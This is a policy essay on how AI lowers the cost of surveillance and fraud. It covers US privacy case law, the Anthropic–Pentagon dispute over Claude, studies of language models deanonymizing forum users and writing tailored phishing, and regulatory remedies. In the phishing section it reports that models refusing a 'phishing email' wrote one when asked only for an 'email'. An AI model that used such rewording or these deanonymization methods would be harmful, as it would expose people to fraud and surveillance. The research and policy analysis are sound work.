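Woodrow Hartzog, co-author of the article on scale, and the philosopher Evan Selinger argue in "Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity" (2015) that information is safer when it is hard to find or understand, even if it isn't secret. They call this *obscurity*. Everyone on the street can see a woman walking to a clinic, but strangers don't know her name and soon forget her. The U.S. Supreme Court had accepted a version of this argument in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record from journalists. Each entry might be public in some courthouse, but the Court saw a vast difference between scattered files and one computerised summary.

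Orin Kerr, a specialist in the law of police searches, offers a way to choose a baseline in "An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment" (2011). The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Kerr argues that judges tighten its rules when a new technology makes it much easier for the police to gather evidence, and loosen them when technology helps criminals, in order to restore the earlier balance. In 1925, for example, the Supreme Court let police search cars without a warrant if they had good reason to expect contraband, because a car could be gone before an officer found a judge. In 2001 the Court tightened the rules by requiring a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house.

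The theory works in both directions, so it is a better response to the worry about fugitives than Surden's. But judges have to decide which earlier balance to restore, and they seldom have figures for how much a technology has helped either side.

### The hourly price of a tail

In "Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" (2014), lawyer Kevin Bankston and technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated how much it cost the police per hour to track one suspect's location. The hourly rates below are theirs, and the totals multiply those rates by the 672 hours in 28 days.

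| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Covert team of five cars | $275 | $185,000 |
| Radio beeper, with officers following nearby | about $105 | $71,000 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17, depending on the company | $30 to $2,800 |

The police pay a five-car team for every extra hour. Nearly all the expense of a GPS device is in fitting it, so the average hourly cost falls from $10 over one day to $0.36 over four weeks. The beeper saved only about 60% compared with the five-car team because officers still had to stay within range of its signal.

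Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that if a new method costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, it probably violates people's expectations of privacy, and police should need a warrant. The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions up to that time, which allowed a beeper on public roads in 1983 and objected to a GPS device in 2012. But they knew those results when they chose the threshold, and nothing in the Constitution makes ten the right number. Police would also struggle to apply a rule that changed whenever a phone company raised its fees.

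### How the price became part of the law

*United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a GPS device that investigators had attached to a suspected drug dealer's car for 28 days without a valid warrant. All nine justices ruled against the government. The majority opinion relied on the physical act of attaching the device to someone's property, so it offered little protection against tracking that needs no such device.

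Five justices, in two separate opinions, went further. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for four of them that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long surveillance was difficult and expensive, so people reasonably expected that the police would not record a car's every movement for weeks. Surden's argument was similar, but Alito drew a legal conclusion from it. He thought shorter tracking would still be acceptable and that legislators were better placed than judges to write the rules.

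In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made this reasoning law. While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI obtained records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, which showed an average of 101 locations a day. The government relied on the *third-party doctrine*, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a business, such as a bank. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to extend the doctrine to these records. Phones go almost everywhere with their owners, so the police could cheaply reconstruct anyone's past movements, even if they hadn't suspected that person at the time.

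The decision covered seven days or more of phone records. The justices expressly left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant. They also declined to rule on requests for data on every phone near a particular place, or on collection for foreign affairs and national security.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled part of this in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. A man had stolen $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to identify phones within a boundary at a given time. Google recorded the location of participating users' phones about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. It found 19 phones within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police asked for two hours of movements for nine of them, then for the names of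 three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. This growth is the best available measure of how much police behaviour changed once the search became easy, though it doesn't show how often police solved a crime using one of these warrants.

The Court held that obtaining even two hours of phone location data from a company is a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, repeated the point about cost, but she also said that an intrusion doesn't have to last a certain time before constitutional protection begins. She asked how many hours would be too many, and whether the police could wait half an hour and ask again. The Court thus moved from a line based on the amount of surveillance to one based on the type of data. The new line is much easier for police to follow, but it depends less on what surveillance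 costs.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should be a search if an officer could have followed him for the same time without a warrant. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, a two-hour tail costs $550, which a police force investigating a $195,000 robbery could easily afford. The best answer is that the police could not have tailed him at all, because they didn't know whom to follow until after the robbery. To get the same information in 2019 without phone data, they would have had to follow everybody in advance.

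Alito dissented, as he had in *Carpenter*. He thought two hours was too short to reveal much about a person's life, and pointed out that users could decline Google's location service and still have a working phone. He also complained that the Court was ruling on an obsolete technique. Google had moved the records from its servers to users' phones in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This software change restored a practical barrier a year before the Court ruled, although other companies may still hold similar records.

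In *Chatrie*, the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so nobody yet knows how precise a geofence warrant has to be. The majority also did not discuss how the law applies when the government buys location data instead of demanding it.

Government agencies maintain that they don't need a warrant to buy data, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Phone apps collect their users' locations and pass them to data brokers, which sell them to advertisers and the government. Motherboard reported in 2020 that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not revealed how much,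 so outsiders can't measure how far its surveillance of Americans has grown.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

These purchases were central to a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

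Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement on 26 February 2026 that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, he argued, but AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a whole population. If such surveillance is legal, Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up". In McKenna and Hartzog's terms, this is a claim that scale is different. Anthropic also had a narrower concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

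The Pentagon's chief technology officer answered that no extra restriction was needed, because the law and the department's policies already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI, told Axios that those policies were sufficient and that the quarrel was mostly about personalities and politics. The Pentagon also had an argument that applies even if the law is inadequate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but have no say over a company's terms of service.

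That objection is serious, and a contract is also a weak safeguard because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms. But if the law already prohibited everything Anthropic wanted to prohibit, the clause would have restricted the Pentagon very little beyond what the law required.

Anthropic and the Pentagon seem to have meant different things by surveillance. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, cite a New York Times report that Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the main foreign intelligence statute. Anthropic refused to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. Just Security points out that the Pentagon does not count buying such data as mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon could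 therefore truthfully promise to obey the law and still do what Anthropic feared.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and said the agreement banned mass domestic surveillance. Axios reported that it did not explicitly rule out the use of purchased data. Within days OpenAI announced additional wording against deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The change made OpenAI's position on surveillance look more like Anthropic's. It also weakened the argument that existing law was enough, because a supplier that fully trusted the law would not have needed the additional wording.

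On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier it believes could sabotage or spy on its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. A judge in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under one of the statutes. The judge added that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier.

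In September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion on the other statute, by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

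Neither decision settles whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans, because the courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other technology companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its model out of this work but did not limit the work.

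### What it costs to identify a stranger

Amodei's claim about what AI can do is easier to test than his claim about the law. During the Vietnam War, an Army programme used about 1,500 agents to watch protest groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Later software reduced the labour by linking records in different databases that shared a name or phone number. Language models can also make such links from what people write, even when nothing in the text directly identifies them.

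In "Beyond Memorization" (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models posts from real Reddit accounts and asked for personal details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The models worked 240 times as fast as human investigators, at about a hundredth of the cost.

"Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs" (2026), by Simon Lermen and colleagues, went beyond guessing that someone is, say, a well-paid woman in Melbourne, and tested whether AI could name the person. The researchers selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to a LinkedIn profile, so their identities were known. They removed the direct identifiers and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly named 226 of them, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest.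 Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that the researchers thought would take a skilled person hours. At $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used for a police agent, three hours of work would cost $150.

At these prices, an agency could try to identify 100,000 anonymous accounts for $100,000 to $400,000. If the error rate stayed the same, the AI agent would name the wrong person about 7,400 times. Those people might be questioned further at the border or put on a watchlist.

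The real success rate might be lower, because people who publish their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying very hard to hide. A careful whistleblower who writes little and reveals no personal details would be harder to find. In a separate test, Tianshi Li examined 24 interviews with scientists from a set that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Using AI tools with web search, Li linked six of them to particular scientific works, and in some cases to a specific person.

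So there is good evidence for the technical half of Amodei's argument. But these experiments mostly used text that anyone could read for free, rather than records from data brokers. An agency that combined the two would presumably do better, but there is no public measurement of how much.

### Regulating the AI, the purchase or the combination

A rule that names AI would address the most recent change. Congress could, for example, ban defence agencies from using language models on bulk data about Americans. This would put into law the restriction Anthropic tried to set by contract, and it would bind every supplier. But agencies could go back to the older software that links databases, which already produces detailed accounts of people's daily routines. The rule would also be hard to draft, because an analyst may use a language model to translate a document or to find everyone likely to attend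 a protest, and only the second use is the problem.

A law restricting data purchases would not need to define AI. The House of Representatives passed one in 2024, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and similar bills were still pending in mid-2026. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, identified the lack of such a statute as a central weakness of existing law.

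A rule on government purchases of location data is probably the best place to start, because each purchase leaves a contract and a payment that an inspector can find, and there are few government buyers. The rule would also remove an odd result of *Chatrie*, that the police need a warrant to demand two hours of a suspect's movements from a company but might not need one to buy a year of them.

The bill was open to reasonable objections. Commercial data helps agencies find terrorists and foreign spies, and government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence will fall behind if it neglects such sources. A ban that applied only to the government would also leave foreign governments and private companies free to buy the same records. But under the bill, an agency with good evidence against a suspect could still have gone to a judge to get the data.

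Another answer is to limit what the brokers may collect. Much of this data exists because people tapped "agree" on an app. Hartzog argues in *What is Privacy?* that such consent does not account for harm to society as a whole. A user of the prayer app might not mind sharing one location, but could hardly have foreseen that the military would want everybody's location.

A rule on purchases would not cover public posts or records the government already holds. Only a rule on *aggregation*, combining scattered records into a profile, would cover those. Aggregation is also closest to the harm that Surden, Hartzog and Selinger describe, in which the collection is harmful even though each record may be harmless.

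It is hard to decide when a few records become a profile. Kagan refused to draw such a line in *Chatrie*. Kerr has long criticised the idea that a series of lawful observations can add up to an unlawful search, because officers can't tell in advance when they will cross the line. A legislature can choose a number more easily than a court can. It could require a judge's approval before an agency runs any search designed to return profiles of more than, say, 50 Americans who are not suspects. Inspectors would then need reliable logs of every search, because an agency can combine records it already holds without making a purchase that they could trace.

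Current American policy leaves such decisions mostly to the agencies. Under a 2024 framework, each intelligence agency decides which commercial data is sensitive, and the framework does not specify that location data always is. In June 2026 Trump replaced his predecessor's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but, as Just Security notes, does not detail how agencies should ensure it.

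### Europe's ban on scraping faces

The European Union has banned one kind of aggregation. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited anyone from selling or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. The main target was Clearview AI, an American company that has collected tens of billions of photographs and lets police search them by face. Before Clearview, a photograph on a holiday blog was obscure in Hartzog and Selinger's sense, because a stranger who saw the face had no practical way to find the name.

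Between 2022 and 2024 the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch data protection authorities fined Clearview a total of more than €90 million. They did not need the AI Act to do so, because the EU's general privacy law applies whether or not a company uses AI. Clearview says it does no business in the EU, and it has resisted paying. An AI-specific rule wouldn't solve that problem, because regulators would still have to collect the fine from a company with no European office.

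The ban does make the law clearer. Under the general law, a regulator has to examine why a company is processing the data and whether its interests outweigh those of the people photographed. Under the AI Act, the regulator only has to show that the company used AI to build such a database by indiscriminate scraping. The ban also applies to organisations that use these systems, so a European police force can't avoid it by hiring an outside supplier.

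Some of the ban's limits come from naming the technology. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban does not apply if no AI system is involved in the scraping, even though the people in the photographs would be just as easy to find. It covers only faces, so it would not cover voices or the identification of anonymous writers from their posts. A ban on using untargeted scraping to build any database that lets strangers identify people would cover all of these cases, but it might also catch ordinary search engines, which index names and pictures for anyone to search.

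The ban would not have resolved the dispute in Washington even if Congress had copied it word for word. It does not cover purchased location records, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

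## Fraud: when a tailored lie costs almost nothing

An AI agent that can work out who wrote an anonymous post can also collect what a fraudster needs to write that person a convincing email. Restricting data brokers would not stop the fraudster, because an employer's staff page and a few social media posts may be enough. This kind of fraud is already a crime almost everywhere. American prosecutors can charge it as wire fraud, an offence Congress created in 1952. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, whether the fraudster used a telegram or a chatbot. Any case for a new rule therefore has to rest on the amount of fraud or on how hard it has become to stop.

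### Why most scams were crude

For decades strangers have emailed people to offer them a share of a dead official's millions, and the emails have hardly become more believable. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why. Emailing another million people costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that somebody has to keep up by hand, and most people who reply become suspicious and drop out before they pay. Mentioning Nigeria, which many people already associate with this fraud, puts off almost everyone except the most gullible. A more plausible email would bring in more victims but less profit, because the scammer would waste more time on people who never pay.

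*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) separates scalable attacks, whose total cost barely rises when the number of targets doubles, from attacks that need extra work for each target. *Phishing* is usually scalable. The attacker poses as a trusted sender, such as a bank, to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. *Spear phishing*, which uses information about the specific victim, was Herley's example of an attack that does not scale.

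Bulk attacks persuaded very few of the many people they reached. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a criminal spam network and changed its pill advertisements to link to a harmless copy of the seller's website. After almost 350 million emails, 28 people had tried to buy something.

Tailored attacks worked far better, but the attacker had to choose targets with a lot to steal. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley pointed out that wealth is so concentrated that such an attacker would ignore the vast majority of people. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. This practical barrier protected many people who took no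 precautions.

### The break-even point

Herley's condition for a profitable crime is that the average gain must exceed the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning stolen access into money. It helps to separate what the attacker spends on every attempt from what he spends only when an attempt succeeds. The attack then pays if

p(G − K) > c

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a successful attack, K is the cost of collecting the money and c is the cost of each attempt. Rearranged, this gives G > K + c/p. The right-hand side is the *break-even point*, the smallest gain from a victim at which the attack still pays.

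The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that 2% of attempts succeed, so the attacker makes 50 attempts for each victim.

| Cost of collecting the money | Break-even gain at $20 per attempt | Break-even gain at $0.20 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,100 | $110 |
| Nothing | $1,000 | $10 |

With a collection cost of $100, making each attempt a hundred times cheaper lowers the break-even point to a tenth of what it was. If collection were free, it would fall to a hundredth. The smaller drop is still enough to make somebody with $500 in the bank worth a tailored lie, which they were not before. But the attacker has little left to gain from even cheaper lies. If each attempt cost nothing, the break-even point would fall only from $110 to $100. If the police and the banks could raise the cost of collection to $500, the break-even point would rise from $110 to $510.

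Herley had good reasons to think that collecting the money was expensive. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password needs a *money mule*, someone who receives the stolen money and forwards it in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before banks start reversing the transfers. Herley concluded that the shortage of mules, not of passwords, limited such theft. Cheap lies don't by themselves supply more mules, although fraudsters can use such lies to recruit some.

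The example assumes that collecting the money costs the same for every victim. If a launderer instead takes half of whatever comes in, the lower limit nearly disappears. At $0.20 per attempt, the attacker breaks even at $20. Real criminals probably pay both fixed costs and percentages, so the poorest victims are safer than the second row of the table suggests but less safe than the first row suggests.

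A scammer also has to correspond with each target between the first email and the payment, and that work is why Nigerian scammers were so choosy. If a chatbot can write to a thousand doubtful people for weeks at almost no cost, the scammer no longer needs to drive them away with an absurd story.

### Experiments on AI-written phishing

Early language models wrote mediocre phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails people wrote by following an expert set of rules.

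A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole job in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who gave their affiliation and field and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. For two of the groups, an AI agent searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and composed an email to fit it. In one of these two groups, a human could correct the agent's work.

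| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a human | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 members, so a few more clicks could have changed the order of the last three. The experts sent all their recipients the same email, an invitation to join a multidisciplinary research project. It did as well as the AI's individually tailored emails, so the experiment doesn't show that close tailoring persuades people better than a good general letter to students. The general letter would do worse with a more varied audience, where automatic tailoring should help most.

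Researching a person and writing them a tailored phishing email took about 34 minutes by hand, while the AI did both for roughly four cents. At those rates, profiling and emailing a million people would cost $40,000 with AI, compared with more than half a million hours of human work. The AI's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and 4% described the wrong person. Gathering personal details about a million people is therefore largely no longer an obstacle. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences.

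Nobody in the experiment lost money, and a click is only the first step towards a loss. The volunteers were also expecting emails, though not these ones. Other tests have produced much lower click rates. In 2025 Reuters journalists working with Heiding had chatbots write phishing emails and sent some to 108 older volunteers in California. About 11% clicked. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, compares AI and human attackers in simulated attacks on its customers' employees. In 2023 its human team caught 4.2% of recipients and the AI caught 2.9%. By March 2025 the AI caught 2.8% and the human team 2.3%. Across these tests AI caught up with skilled people within about two years, but the share of people who click depends heavily on who they are and what they expect.

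For "Love, Lies, and Language Models" (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks winning someone's affection before suggesting an investment. They estimated that 87% of the work was routine conversation that AI could take over, and found that scam organisations were already using language models widely. They then ran a small experiment in which volunteers chatted for a week without knowing which of their partners was a machine. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, against 18% for the human operators. If this holds up in larger studies, AI has made it cheap to win a victim's trust, which used to take so much labour that scammers had to be selective.

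### What the FBI's figures can show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime, first counted AI-related complaints in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of just over a million complaints in 2025, 22,364 mentioned AI. The people who made them reported losing $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total.

| Type of crime | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | Share mentioning AI |
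|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating the government | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money. It is the fraud most like the phishing experiments, and 135 complaints about it mentioned AI. The best-known AI scam, a phone call in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, accounts for little of the total reported losses. The FBI puts losses to such "distress" scams at just over $5 million.

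These figures may be far too low. Victims can report only what they noticed, and they can't tell from a well-written email whether a machine wrote it. The FBI suggests that many people who lost money to investment fraud did not realise how far AI was involved. Many fraud victims also never report the crime, often out of shame.

The figures may also be too high. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI, which doesn't show that anyone used AI to deceive the victim. Many investment fraudsters claim to use AI to pick winning trades, so a victim's complaint may mention AI even if a person wrote every message. Investment fraud makes up 70% of the AI-related losses, so this could inflate the total a great deal. Where criminals did use AI, they might have stolen the same money without it. The headline figures are also not very precise, since the FBI's breakdown by type of crime accounts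 for only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses.

The trade publication SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling" in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is a fair guess about how often criminals use AI, but the losses that AI caused could be more or less than $893 million.

The trend in total losses doesn't settle the matter either. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and then took three years to double again. If cheap AI text had been the main cause of the increase, losses should have grown faster after 2022 than before. Phishing complaints fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, while losses to most other kinds of fraud grew.

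Easier ways to collect the money explain the earlier growth at least as well. When Herley wrote, a thief usually had to get money out of a bank that could reverse the payment. Cryptocurrency payments are very hard to reverse and cross borders in minutes. In 2025, complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all reported losses. The cryptocurrency label is as loose as the one for AI, but victims are much more likely to know how they paid than who or what wrote to them.

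### How much of the risk is new

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues designed a procedure for this kind of evidence. Their framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* is meant for models that anyone can download, but it works as well for AI in general. An analyst should

1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how;
2. describe the risk that already exists without the new models;
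3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. present evidence of the marginal risk that remains despite those defences;
5. consider how easily people could defend against it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* tested its framework for assessing risk on seven earlier studies and found six of them incomplete. In one of the six, from 2023, Julian Hazell had language models write spear-phishing emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, without sending them. Hazell described the threat clearly but did not examine how well existing filters stop such emails, whether AI would help attackers get past them, or what his argument assumed. An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, as the paper notes, but it can't show on its own that the danger has grown.

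The later experiments fill some of these gaps. Heiding and colleagues compared AI with ordinary spam and with human experts, who are the right baseline for a serious criminal. AI did not raise the success rate above the experts', but it removed nearly all the cost. It therefore saves money for a gang that already employs good writers, and it lets an amateur who could not write a convincing English letter produce one.

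AI may save fraudsters only a modest amount on cryptocurrency investment scams, the largest category of loss. According to the FBI, organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. That labour made long conversations with targets cheap before chatbots could hold them. AI lets the criminals run more conversations in more languages, but its effect has to be measured against an industry that had already removed much of the practical barrier.

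The experiments provide the least evidence about existing defences. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters, and they rewrote the ordinary spam until email programs accepted it. An attacker who sends a million messages can't be so discreet. AI can make every email different, but filters also consider where a message comes from and where its links lead, and Herley noted that the size of scalable attacks makes them detectable.

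Defenders can use the same models. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. An unusable filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten would still have passed the same test about 15% of the time. Training employees to be careful has helped less than many employers hope. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) followed about 19,500 hospital employees for eight months and found that training reduced their failure rate in simulated phishing attacks by only 1.7%.

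This suggests that the marginal risk is real but uneven. It is probably highest for people with moderate savings, whom criminals used to consider not worth researching, and for families who would recognise a relative's voice and trust it. It is lower for large companies, which skilled criminals were already targeting. The main uncertainty is how quickly the models improve. The 2024 experiment used models that their developers have since replaced several times. For ethical reasons, no public experiment has measured how much money a current model could extract from a representative group of people.

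### Heavier sentences and duties on toolmakers

The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud if the offender used AI, to as much as $2 million for bank fraud. Supporters can reasonably argue that someone who uses a machine to deceive thousands deserves more punishment than someone who deceives a neighbour, but federal sentencing guidelines already recommend longer sentences as the losses and the number of victims grow, whatever tool the offender used. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove the use of AI when victims often can't tell whether the offender used it.

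A heavier penalty also does little to deter people whom the police rarely catch. The organisers of the largest scams live abroad, and some of the people who type the messages are prisoners. Arrests are possible with foreign help. The FBI reports about 175 arrests in India in 2025, after joint operations with the local police against fraudulent call centres. Such cooperation depends more on investigators and patience than on a new offence.

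The FTC chose a technology-neutral rule. Since April 2024 its impersonation rule has prohibited anyone from falsely posing as a business or a government body in trade. This was already unlawful as a deceptive practice, but the rule lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties in court. In 2021 the Supreme Court had removed the agency's main way of recovering victims' losses. The FTC brought five cases under the rule in its first year, which may have been worthwhile but can't have much effect on tens of thousands of scams.

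In February 2024 the FTC proposed to extend its impersonation rule in two ways, and more than a year later it had adopted neither. One change would cover the impersonation of private individuals, such as a grandchild or a romantic partner. The other would make suppliers liable for providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, a customer would use for unlawful impersonation. The FTC gave AI as a reason for the proposal, but the supplier provision would apply equally to someone who prints false identity cards.

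The supplier rule's reach would depend on the words "reason to know". It would easily cover a seller who advertises a chatbot to criminals but would hardly apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when simply asked for an "email". They concluded that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also block honest users. Romance scams are even harder to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them because a scammer's small talk resembles ordinary conversation.

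A duty on suppliers makes more sense for voice cloning. Before copying a voice, a company can ask the speaker to read out a fresh sentence, which proves consent fairly well and takes an honest customer a minute. When Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no meaningful safeguard of this kind. The duty would name a type of AI system, and this would be justified because the supplier can check the speaker's consent when neither the victim nor the phone company can. Criminals could still run free software at home, so the duty would mostly stop casual offenders, as banknote detectors in copiers do. The FCC's ruling on AI voices requires the caller to get consent from the person who answers, not from the person whose voice is used.

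### Making banks pay, and making money hard to collect

Since October 2024, Britain has generally required banks to refund customers who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they are vulnerable. In the United States, a bank must usually refund a transfer made by a thief, but not one that a customer was deceived into making.

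The British scheme cleverly splits the cost between the sending and receiving banks. A receiving bank used to lose little when it let a mule open an account, because the victim banked elsewhere. It now has a reason to find and close such accounts, which raises K for every fraudster who needs one. The sending bank has a reason to question an unusual payment, which lowers p, and neither bank has to find out whether AI wrote the lie.

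Victims have benefited. In the first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in cases the rules cover, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The effect on fraud itself is less clear. The banks' association, UK Finance, reported that cases of this type of fraud fell 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but losses rose 12% to £257.5 million. Perhaps banks stopped many small scams while criminals concentrated on larger ones, but a few months of data aren't enough to establish that. The rules also don't cover transfers abroad, or money that victims move to their own cryptocurrency accounts and then lose, so fraudsters have a strong incentive to steer people towards both.

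Banks object that they pay for fraud that reaches victims through other companies. UK Finance says most cases begin online, often on social media. European Union negotiators accepted part of this argument in November 2025, when they provisionally agreed that platforms should compensate banks if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. That would give platforms a reason to act before a victim goes to her bank.

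The best evidence for targeting the way fraudsters collect money comes from spam, an older business. In "Click Trajectories" (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced everything a spammer needed to sell pills, fake watches and pirated software. They examined close to a billion web addresses from spam and made more than a hundred purchases to see which banks processed the payments. Web addresses and servers were cheap and quick to replace, but three banks handled the card payments for 95% of the goods in the study. Setting up a new account with such a bank took time and money, which made payment processing a chokepoint in a business that seemed to have no other.

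In a 2012 follow-up study, Damon McCoy and colleagues found that when trademark owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, banks closed the sellers' accounts, and some of the businesses behind the spam could no longer take cards. This didn't require the police to find the spammers or anyone to define spam.

Modern fraudsters are harder to stop through the payment system, because their victims don't expect to receive pills and will pay in whatever way the fraudster suggests. But fraudsters still have to collect the money, and an FBI team asks banks to freeze it before it moves on. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. One of those cases shows why it can be better to target a bank account than a message. In March a Missouri pensioner who was buying a property wired $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's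 owner was the victim of another scam and had instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account after receiving a fraudulent email. Because the receiving bank had already been warned, the city's bank could recall the payment.

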